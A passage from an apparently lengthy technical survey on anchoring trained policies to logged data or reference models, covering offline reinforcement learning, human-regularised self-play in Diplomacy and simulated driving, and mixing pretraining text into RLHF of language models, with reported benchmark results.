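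One experiment compared these signals on their own by training policies to imitate expert logs of three simulated robots without any reward. Squared error worked much better than BRAC's reverse KL and also beat forward KL. The paper's own signal, derived from reverse KL, beat squared error on one robot and roughly matched it on the other two. The test doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the policies trained with BRAC's reverse KL and forward KL sample actions from a distribution, while those trained with squared error and the paper's signal output a single action.

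The signal that Cai and colleagues derived also differs from reverse KL in practice. At the setting they used, and apart from a weight for each state, it minimises

(π(s) − a)² − (π(s) − m)²,

where m is the midpoint of two actions drawn at random from the log. The two π(s)² terms cancel, leaving −2 · π(s) · (a − m) and terms that the policy can't affect. On average, this pushes the policy away from the log's overall mean, in the direction of the mean action for the current state. In the obstacle example, if the log's overall mean is also 0, the average push is zero and the policy has no reason to choose either side.

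Even so, the full method averaged 62.0 on logs that mixed random behaviour with better behaviour, compared with 49.4 for TD3+BC. Part of the gain may come from the weight for each state, which makes imitation stronger where the logged actions agree and weaker where they vary.

A more direct remedy is a policy that can represent several distinct actions. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces Diffusion-QL, whose policy is a diffusion model trained with the usual squared error in the predicted noise. Once a noisy action is near the logged actions that steer left, nearly all the logged actions that could have produced it also steer left, so the average prediction points left too.

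The paper tests this on a log of 10,000 two-dimensional actions in four tight clusters above, below, left and right of an empty centre. A single bell curve fitted to the log put most of its probability in the empty space between the clusters. A diffusion model with 50 steps reproduced all four clusters. When training also included rewards, Diffusion-QL found the best cluster but TD3+BC did not. With only two steps, the diffusion policy produced some actions where there were no data.

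On standard benchmarks, Diffusion-QL uses five diffusion steps. Its average score on nine locomotion logs was 88.0, compared with a published 75.3 for TD3+BC. To isolate the effect of the policy model, the paper kept the Q-learning the same and replaced the diffusion model with an older kind of generative model. The average on three of the logs fell from 106.9 to 76.6, mostly because of one robot on which the older model's results varied widely between runs.

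ReBRAC averages 88.5 on the same nine tasks, although its policy outputs only one action per state. These logs may therefore rarely contain several distinct good actions for the same state, which would fit Wu and colleagues' suggestion that noise mainly makes the states more varied.

Diffusion policies can also be trained with a penalty for moving away from a fitted model. In *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) first fit a diffusion model to the log and then train a second one for reward. The probability of a finished action is hard to compute, so their method, BDPO, compares the two models at every denoising step. Each step samples from a bell curve of known width, which makes the KL divergence between the two models easy to compute at that step. The penalty is the sum of these values along the path from noise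 to action.

BDPO's penalty provably has the same best policy as an ordinary reverse KL penalty on the finished action. That policy is the exponential tilt of the fitted model. Diffusion-QL sends the gradient of Q back through every denoising step. BDPO avoids this computation by training an extra network to estimate the value of partly denoised actions, which lets it update one step at a time. BDPO outperformed earlier offline methods on D4RL.

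### Where the logs come from

In all of these comparisons, both anchors come from the same log. BRAC's clone is a model of the logged actions, and TD3+BC uses the actions themselves. The results therefore bear on whether to fit a density or use raw samples, though even that question is confounded by the shape of the policy and the direction of KL. They don't compare human data with a pretrained model. A language model's reference was trained on far more text than any fine-tuning set contains, and it has abilities that the policy could lose. TD3+BC trains a new actor, which has no earlier abilities to lose.

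Many of the logs also contain no human behaviour. Wu and colleagues recorded partly trained agents, and the "medium" locomotion logs in D4RL come from an agent trained to about a third of expert performance. People supplied some of the logs for the robot hand. On the human log for spinning a pen, cloning alone scored 34.4, tuned TD3+BC 81.8 and ReBRAC 103.5. On the human logs for opening a door, hammering a nail and moving a ball, TD3+BC and ReBRAC both scored below 1. Rudner and colleagues' method succeeded on a door-opening task, but it could practise live.

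### When the log is poor

Anchoring a policy to a log also pulls it towards the log's mistakes. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that cloning can perform poorly when a log mixes expert behaviour with irrelevant behaviour, and that offline reinforcement learning can do better by combining useful segments from different imperfect attempts. An imitation term on every logged action makes this harder because it also encourages the policy to copy the segments that aren't useful.

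In an extreme case from Cai and colleagues' experiments, TD3+BC scored 105.7 when trained on a log of expert walking, but only 3.5 after they added random behaviour to the log without removing any expert data. Their own method fell from 106.9 to 20.7. On a hopping robot, however, TD3+BC dropped only from 111.2 to 99.7, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that imitating logged actions limits how well a policy can perform. At the best action, the gradient of Q is zero. If the logged action is different, the gradient of the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one is not zero, so training moves the policy away from the best action. The paper also proves similar results for KL penalties and for likelihood terms weighted by the quality of each action.

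In the paper's test problem, the value of a two-dimensional action is minus its squared distance from (0, 0), and the logged actions are scattered around (2, 2). With a perfect critic, TD3+BC would choose (2, 2) divided by 1 + λ. The average absolute value of Q over the log is 10, so the usual setting gives λ = 0.25 and an action of (1.6, 1.6). More data of the same kind would not change this. In the paper's experiment, all three forms of imitation produced actions between the logged ones and the best one.

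The remedy is to change which action the policy imitates. Halfway through training, the method starts comparing each logged action with one from a slowly updated copy of the policy. If moving toward the copy's action aligns better with the direction in which Q increases, the policy imitates that action instead. The replacement gets less weight if its Q is far from the average for that state, since an unusual value may be an extrapolation error.

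| Training on nine locomotion logs | Average score |
|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 75.3 |
| Dropping logged actions that point away from higher Q | 78.7 |
| Replacing actions, without the reduced weight | 74.3 |
| Full method | 87.7 |

Averaged over the algorithms tested, the gains were largest on logs that contained the most poor actions, as the theory predicts. Replacing actions without the safeguard did slightly worse than leaving the log unchanged (third row), so a developer can't rely on the critic alone. In mazes, the full method raised TD3+BC's score only from 0.2 to 2.0.

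The proof shows that a ceiling exists, but not how much it lowers performance in practice. ReBRAC imitates the logged actions as they are, yet its average of 88.5 on the same nine tasks is slightly higher than the full method's. Better networks and tuned penalties can therefore improve performance by a similar amount. The ceiling is also relative to a policy based on the true value of every action, while the anchor is there because an offline critic only estimates those values.

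### Relaxing the anchor during live trials

Once a policy can act in the real environment, it can test the actions that the critic overrates. The anchor is then less necessary, but it still limits how much the policy can improve. Some developers therefore train offline first and weaken the penalty when live trials begin.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a language model trained with a fixed reward model. Trying an overrated action on a robot reveals the action's true reward, but the reward model will keep giving an overrated answer the same mistaken score.

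Tarasov and colleagues used Beeson and Montana's schedule, which steadily lowers the actor penalty to half its initial strength. They also switched off the critic penalty and did no further tuning. The table gives the average score before and after live training.

| Method | Mazes | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 46.4 → 54.8 | 22.1 → 31.3 |
| ReBRAC | 75.7 → 85.2 | 24.0 → 100.1 |
| Cal-QL | 53.0 → 97.3 | −0.8 → −0.8 |

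Cal-QL, designed for moving from offline to live training, did better than ReBRAC in the mazes but learned nothing with the robot hand. ReBRAC's hand results improved greatly, including on the door and hammer tasks, where it had scored almost nothing offline, but its score in one large maze fell from 47.0 to 39.5. The comparison did not include a version of ReBRAC that kept its penalties at full strength, so live training alone might account for much of the improvement.

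## Self-play with a human anchor

Live practice can correct an agent's mistaken estimates, but when a task involves other people, developers usually have to simulate them. In self-play, copies of the agent play the other people. An agent trained this way can become very strong and still be unable to work with people, because it has only learned to work with itself. Anchoring the agent to human data removes much of this problem in the board game Diplomacy and in simulated driving, and in driving it required surprisingly little data.

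### Many conventions, equal rewards

Self-play can work without human data in games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If training settles, it settles on an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When such a game favors neither player, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

That guarantee does not hold when agents need to cooperate. Traffic flows equally well whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, so a reward for arriving safely does not favor the local rule. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained a group of ten simulated drivers on a grid in each of 20 runs. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Each group did well on its own, but a driver moved into a group with the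 opposite habit earned much less.

The remedy was to add a term to the training objective based on recorded actions from the group the agent would join. Twenty recorded actions, two from each driver, were enough for self-play to produce an agent that drove on the correct side of the road. Cloning the same 20 actions without self-play produced a bad driver.

In a second game, a speaker used 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and speakers and listeners from separately trained pairs could not understand each other. A modest number of recordings again fixed this.

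Recordings can also lead to a better convention than self-play alone would. In a version of the Stag Hunt, two players earn 5 points each by catching a stag together, or 1 point for picking a plant alone. Self-play alone never led the players to hunt together, because hunting is worthless until the partner has learned to hunt too. Adding recordings of hunters often led them to do so.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that recordings help in games where players gain more from following a convention when their partners follow it more closely. The proof uses the recordings only to set the starting policies. A permanent data term can create stable outcomes that the original game lacks. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who matches them. If the term forces one player to choose A, the other four can still settle on B. Fading the term out avoids this, although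 a fixed weight caused no problems in the experiments.

### How piKL plans a move

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and a player is unlikely to win without help. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal through moves, such as by supporting a neighbour's army.

A policy cloned from human games predicts human moves well but plays weakly. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses such a policy as the anchor for a search on every turn. Its method, piKL, builds on regret minimisation, in which each player repeatedly shifts probability toward the actions that would have done best so far.

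1. The clone proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders.
2. Each player draws an action from its current policy, and a network trained on human games estimates how well each player would do.
3. For each candidate action a, a player updates Q(a), the average value that a would have earned against the others' choices so far.
4. Each player then adopts a new policy, proportional to exp( ( Q(a) + λ · ln anchor(a) ) / ( κ + λ ) ).
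5. After 512 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the agent draws its real move from the average of its policies.

Here λ is the strength of the anchor, and κ shrinks toward zero over the rounds. Once κ is negligible, the policy is proportional to anchor(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ). This is the exponential tilt again, because piKL penalises reverse KL from the clone. Unlike the reward in language-model training, Q depends on six other players who are adjusting their own policies at the same time.

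At a moderate λ, a player gives up habits that lose a lot of reward but mostly avoids strange moves that would gain only a little. Jacob and colleagues also prove that the average policy's KL from the clone is eventually at most the highest possible reward divided by λ. This bound is loose, since it allows 10 nats for rewards up to 1 and λ = 0.1.

### Strength and prediction of human moves

Jacob and colleagues tested one piKL agent against six copies of the clone. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

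| Strength of the anchor | Average score |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No anchor | 46.5% |

With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the clone and played better. With λ at 0.001, it played better and predicted human orders more accurately than the search without an anchor. A mild anchor probably adds strength because the search also uses it to predict the other players, and a search without one predicts moves that human-like players don't make.

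For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used the tree search from AlphaZero, which implicitly penalizes forward KL divergence from a network's initial move probabilities. When the network has learned from human games, this penalty anchors the search to human play. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted correctly, using the best of five search settings.

| Players | Clone alone | Clone with search |
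|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 |

Prediction improved only slightly, but some settings that improved it also won more than 90% of games against the clone. In chess, search helped most with the strongest players, perhaps because they plan further ahead.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which partners give each other hints and score up to 25 points together. A clone predicted 63.6% of human moves but averaged only 8.8 points when paired with a copy of itself. Search without an anchor raised the score to 20.2 but predicted only 25.3% of human moves. An anchored search at λ = 2 scored 21.6 and predicted 62.4%. The anchored agent kept human habits, but the scores don't measure how well it would play with a person, because each agent was paired with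 a copy of itself.

### Varying the strength of the anchor

Using a single λ means modeling every player as equally bound by habit. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a method called DiL-piKL, which draws a new λ for each player in every round of the search from the values 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The agent therefore plans for some players who follow habit closely and others who mainly pursue the best result.

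The agent itself plays at λ = 0.0001, which ties its moves only weakly to the clone, except on the first turn, where a stronger anchor gives it more varied and human-like openings. The human data matter more for modeling the other players.

Bakhtin and colleagues then used DiL-piKL to choose moves in self-play games and trained new policy and value networks on the results, keeping the clone fixed. They trained two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, which differed in how weak the anchor could get during training. Both versions entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, along with BRBot, which had learned to exploit the clone, and DORA, which had learned by self-play without human data. Each game had one agent and six anonymous people. The ranks include only the 43 participants who played at least five games.

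| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

With 50 games per agent, the standard errors are three to four percentage points. The tournament therefore can't establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people, but Diplodocus's lead over DORA is unlikely to be due to luck. DORA's method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so its poor result here fits the argument about conventions. An expert who reviewed DORA's games noticed that it didn't account for vindictiveness, and that in one game it repeatedly played as if a neighbour would not attack.

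Three experts judged the agents without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

Starting self-play with networks trained on human games was not enough to keep an agent close to human play. DNVI started this way but had no anchor afterwards, and it got worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Against a mixed group of other programs it scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

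### Human-regularised driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the idea to driving in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They trained one policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. They trained a second policy by self-play in 200 of the recorded scenes, rewarding it only for reaching a destination and adding a small forward KL penalty for diverging from the imitation policy.

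The policy controlled one car while every other car repeated its recorded path, which approximates driving among people. The table gives percentages for 10,000 scenes not used in training.

| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed humans | Off-road among replayed humans | Goal reached among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 14.1 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 44.0 |
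| Self-play | 8.9 | 27.3 | 7.0 | 67.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 6.4 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 76.3 |
| Replayed humans with anchor | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 72.7 |

Without the anchor, the collision rate tripled when human recordings replaced the copies. The anchor roughly halved collisions with the recordings, but cars drove off the road slightly more often. The clone left the road far more often than the policy anchored to it, so the reward corrected many of the clone's errors. Training directly against replayed humans (last row) led to fewer collisions with them than anchored self-play did, but fewer cars reached their goals.

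Cornelisse and Vinitsky's simulator was slow, which limited how long they could train. *SPACeR* (2025) instead used a large imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset as the anchor. Neither study measured how much human data an anchor needs.

### Ten minutes to 30 hours of data

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of human data by fitting separate clones to 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of Waymo driving. The recordings came only from Waymo's own cars, driven by expert humans. The researchers then froze each clone and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play.

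The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The training loss added

0.075 · KL(clone || policy),

averaged over the states that the policy visited. The penalty thus combines forward KL with on-policy states. Training lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The table gives percentages for 10,000 new scenes with replayed humans. A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving toward it. The last row shows SMART, an imitation model trained on the entire Waymo dataset.

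| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data brought no clear further reduction. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% without an anchor to 2.0% with one.

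Cars trained with the anchor left the road about twice as often as those trained without it, at every amount of data. With the 30-minute anchor, this cancelled the gain from fewer collisions, and 96.8% of cars reached their destination without colliding or leaving the road, compared with 96.7% with no anchor. The figure was 97.6% with the 30-hour anchor and 94.1% with the 10-minute anchor.

The 10-minute anchor also raised the total collision rate from 2.7% to 3.9%. Its clone had nearly three times the prediction loss of the 30-minute clone on new driving, so it may have given high probability to wrong actions in unfamiliar states, which is a known weakness of fitted anchors.

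### What replayed drivers can test

Replayed traffic contains real human timing, spacing and lane choice. A policy that relies on other cars behaving like copies of itself will hit some of the recorded cars, so the test can expose this reliance on habits from self-play.

Replayed drivers, however, never brake or swerve to avoid the policy's car. If that car hesitates at a junction, a recorded car may drive straight into it, so the studies need a rule for assigning fault. The test therefore can't show whether a person would yield, or whether the policy would respond sensibly if one did. It also favours cars that keep to the original driver's timing, because the recorded traffic moved around that driver. Cars without an anchor drove much faster than people and were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route. The anchor reduced this to 5.6 metres, so part of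 the drop in collisions may come from better timing with traffic that can't react.

Results with other traffic suggest this matters. Cornelisse and colleagues chose the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths and also ran them with the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple set of rules for following the car ahead. The table gives at-fault collisions in per cent.

| Anchor data | Replayed humans | Rule-based traffic that reacts |
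|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 hours | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 30 hours | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The anchor helped less when traffic could react, and the 3-hour anchor hardly helped. The advantage over imitation on at-fault collisions also disappeared in these scenes, since SMART's rate was 2.7% with replayed humans.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) compared five driving programs across several kinds of traffic. In interactive scenes, a driver trained by pure self-play scored 59.5 out of 100 among other self-play drivers, 46.7 in rule-based traffic and 38.8 among replayed humans. SMART was the only program whose best score came among replayed humans, which fits the suspicion that replay favours programs that imitate humans. None of the five was trained with a human anchor.

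Another check is to pair policies from separate training runs, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does. This exposes habits specific to one run, but two runs could still share a habit that people don't have. Of these tests, only the Diplomacy tournament had anchored agents play with people who could respond to them.

### Why so little data may be enough

Choosing whether to drive on the left or the right takes one bit of information. Even picking one of the 6,840 codes in the landmark game takes only about 13 bits, and a listener can learn the whole code by hearing the right symbol for each landmark once. Learning to drive from recordings takes far more data, because the recordings have to show what to do in every kind of situation, including how to recover from mistakes that good drivers rarely make. Self-play provides that experience in simulation,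 so the human data only has to show which of many workable ways of driving people use.

The 2026 results fit this explanation. On its own, the 30-minute clone completed 37% of trips among replayed human drivers without a collision or leaving the road, while the policy anchored to it completed 97%. A standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving rose from 0.680 without an anchor to 0.725 with the 30-minute anchor, and more data didn't raise it further.

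As well as choosing between equally good conventions, the anchor supplied preferences from human data that were missing from the reward. Training discounts later rewards, which favoured arriving quickly, and cars without an anchor finished in an average of 38 steps. Anchored cars took 64 steps and left more room for others. Cornelisse and Vinitsky doubt whether a KL penalty can reliably supply such missing preferences.

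The simulation also used real traffic data beyond the 30 minutes of demonstrations. Its road maps, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of recordings. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only ten scenes with the same 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions rose from 0.7% to 14%. Maps and positions are cheaper to collect than demonstrations, but they have to be varied. Half an hour of driving is also unlikely to contain rare conventions, such as making way for an ambulance, and self-play cannot recover a human convention that neither the data nor the reward reflects.

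## Mixing human text into reward training of language models

The simulated drivers were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier abilities to lose. A language model can already translate, summarise and answer questions about a passage before reward training begins, and the training can damage these abilities. OpenAI saw this with InstructGPT in 2022 and mixed ordinary web text into the training, which restored much of what the largest model had lost. The web text acts through weights that the network uses for every kind of text, so it does little to directly limit the replies that earn the reward, whereas a supervised loss on answers that people preferred limits them directly.

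### The InstructGPT objective

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, pretrained on internet text. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the models' answers to 33,000 prompts. A 6-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict the rankings. Reward training then used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, without human answers.

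The objective combines a reward, a reference penalty and a data term:

J = E[ r(x, y) − β · ln( policy(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) ] + γ · E_web[ ln policy(d) ].

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's reply, ref is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and d is a passage of pretraining text. The paper calls the version with γ = 0 "PPO", after the training algorithm (proximal policy optimisation), and the full version "PPO-ptx". The final models used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. These values aren't comparable because the terms are averages over different kinds of text.

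At this β the reference penalty is mild. The reward model's scores are log-odds, so people should prefer a reply that scores 0.2 points higher about 55% of the time. Those 0.2 points are enough to offset the penalty for a log-ratio of 10.

### One PPO-ptx update

Training proceeds in batches of 512 replies.

1. The policy writes a reply to each prompt, and each reply receives a reward and a token-by-token reference penalty, as described earlier.
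2. A separate value network predicts how well each reply will do. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than predicted and lowers the others. It stops pushing a token in the rewarded direction once its probability has moved about 20% from its value when the policy wrote it.
3. The software splits the batch into groups of 64 replies. For each group it computes the gradient from the reward and penalty, then the gradient of the log-likelihood of some web text. It multiplies the second by γ, adds the two together and changes the weights.

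The full run covers 256,000 replies, so the policy answers each prompt about eight times.

The amount of web text matters as well as its weight. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every reply, which doubled the training time. With four, the model's loss on pretraining text often kept rising. With 32, preliminary tests suggested better human ratings, but training took several times as long. They also mixed 10% pretraining text into the earlier supervised stage. Even with the added text, reward training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

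### What the mix restored

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by this kind of training an "alignment tax". The table shows this loss for the 175-billion-parameter models. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP's questions also require steps such as comparing numbers. The translation is from French to English. "With examples" means that the prompt included solved questions.

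| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reward training | Reward training with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

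The mix recovered at least two thirds of the lost performance on every test except DROP without examples, where it recovered about 15%. The demonstrations probably caused most of the loss on that test, since the model trained only on them scored almost as badly.

Some of the decline in scores may reflect answer format rather than lost ability. DROP compares the model's reply with a short target such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. When given solved examples that showed the expected format, the model trained on demonstrations did as well as GPT-3.

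The smaller models benefited less consistently. Without examples in the prompt, mixing in human text barely changed SQuAD scores at 1.3 billion parameters (45.4 to 45.5) or 6 billion (47.4 to 47.2), but with examples it raised them by 10 and 11 points, respectively.

Adding the mix did not change the contractors' preferences much. But web text contains falsehoods and abuse, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that training on it may make some bad behaviour more likely. Human judges found that reward training generally improved on GPT-3's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the mix did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic content out of the web text as one remedy.

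The protection also weakened as training continued. In three training runs of the smallest model that lasted twice as long as usual, scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Why a stronger reference penalty did not do the same

Ouyang and colleagues report that the mix worked better than raising the KL coefficient, based on two sweeps on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In the first, they varied γ and found that values of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP but lowered the reward somewhat. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value.

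In the second sweep, they removed the web text and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. They also made the original GPT-3 the reference model, so the penalty pulled the trained model toward the one whose abilities they wanted to recover. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still fell short of GPT-3's, and the reward dropped sharply.

This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on replies to customers' prompts. A policy can match GPT-3 closely on those replies and still handle a French sentence or a reading passage differently. The policy also started from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already changed, and the penalty couldn't directly undo changes that didn't show up in the replies.

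Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data distribution is critical, but their comparison changed both the text and what the model was anchored to. They didn't test a penalty, computed on web text, for departing from GPT-3's own predictions. In Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment, which involved no reward, such a penalty worked far better than likelihood training on the same text. The InstructGPT result is therefore strong evidence for training on broad text, but weaker evidence that the model must be anchored to the text itself.

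### What the mix does to the replies

A data term computed on replies to the reward-training prompts competes directly with the reward. InstructGPT instead computes its data term on web text, and a web page is rarely a reply to a customer's request. If the model were a lookup table with a separate entry for every context, the web text and the replies would share almost no entries, and the best replies would be the same as without any web text, whatever the value of γ.

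A real network shares weights between predicting web text and replying to instructions. When the reward changes a weight that the model also needs for predicting web text, the likelihood gradient pushes the weight back. The gradient does not oppose a change that affects only replies to instructions. The mix can therefore preserve the model's ability to translate even if the reward training includes no translation prompts, but it can also leave a bad habit in the replies uncorrected.

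Two bias tests in the paper show this pattern. Each item offers two versions of a sentence, for example with "he" or "she", and the score measures how evenly the model divides its probability between them. A score of 1 means an even split. The researchers ran the tests on the sentences alone and again after an instruction to complete them respectfully. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models.

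| Test | Instruction | GPT-3 | Reward training | Reward training with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | None | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender | Be respectful | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs | None | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Be respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

On bare sentences, which look like ordinary text, mixing in human text brought the models' scores back to within 0.01 of GPT-3's on both tests at all three sizes. When the sentences followed the instruction, every model trained with the mix still scored at least 0.10 below GPT-3. The mix seems to have restored the old behaviour on web-like text while leaving much of the new behaviour in place on instructions.

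The replies therefore still need their own anchor. With human text mixed into the training, human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

The first work on RLHF for language models used an adaptive β, as described earlier, and Lambert gives the rule:

new β = β · ( 1 + K · e ),

where e is the relative gap between the measured KL and its target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2, and K sets the speed of adjustment. If the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and K is 0.1, the gap of 0.5 counts as 0.2 and β rises by 2%. The open-source training code open-instruct now simply uses a fixed β of 0.05.

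### Results from other developers

Anthropic's larger models did not lose ability in reward training, even without pretraining text mixed in. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores on seven benchmarks for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Small models lost a lot of ability, but at 13 and 52 billion parameters, the trained models did better than the originals without solved examples in the prompt and equally well with them. The researchers expect that larger models' greater resistance to forgetting helps explain this, and they warn against extrapolating from experiments on small models alone.

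Model size can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI saw large losses at 175 billion parameters. The benchmarks explain part of it, since Anthropic's seven did not include SQuAD, DROP or translation, where OpenAI's losses were largest. But the results do conflict on HellaSwag, which both used, because Anthropic's large models improved and OpenAI's got worse without the mix. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which Anthropic skipped, may have caused much of that loss. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model was already 2.8 points below GPT-3 after training only on demonstrations, and 3.8 points below after reward training.

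Alibaba used both anchors for its first Qwen chat models. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states that a reference penalty with β at 0.04 was enough to prevent losses in common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, though not necessarily in code or mathematics. The reading comprehension result differs from OpenAI's, and the Qwen team limits its claim to the reward model it used.

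The team advises that the data term needs far more pretraining text than reward-training data to be effective. Too large a coefficient considerably slows learning from the reward, while too small a one barely reduces the tax. The report gives no figures for either, so it supports OpenAI's experience but does not identify the useful range.

Qwen's pretraining data also included high-quality instruction examples. If some of these were mixed into reward training, Qwen's data term may have constrained the model's replies more directly than InstructGPT's data term did.

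### Averaging the old and new weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested a remedy that needs neither a penalty nor any extra text. After reward training, they averaged the model's weights with those from before it:

merged weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · new weights.

A developer can try many values of α without retraining. The method still anchors the model to its earlier version, but it limits the distance between their weights instead of the divergence between their outputs.

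Most of the experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, a model whose pretraining data are public. The researchers first trained it on conversations, then on Anthropic's preference data. In each round of reward training, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and OpenLLaMA-3B trained on those answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

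To compare methods fairly, Lin and colleagues measured how much ability each kept at a given reward. Averaging did better than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added weights. In separate runs with PPO, it also did much better than KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

Averaging did better than the pretraining-text term on common-sense questions and translation, but worse on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much pretraining text as reward-training data. The largest amount, 400 million tokens, was only about 0.03% of the pretraining data, and they suggest it contained too little text relevant to some abilities.

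The comparison may understate what a data term can do. InstructGPT used a ratio of eight, after finding that the loss on pretraining text often rose at a ratio of four. The two ratios count data differently, but OpenAI and Alibaba both found that the amount of text matters. This test also paired the data term with supervised training on high-scoring answers collected earlier, rather than with live reward training.

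The averaging ratio can vary between layers. Averaging only the first third of the network's layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The researchers suggest that early layers represent features, such as word meanings, that many tasks share. They then chose a separate ratio for each third of the layers while keeping the average ratio fixed. The table shows the effect on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, with GPT-4 judging the win rate.

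| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
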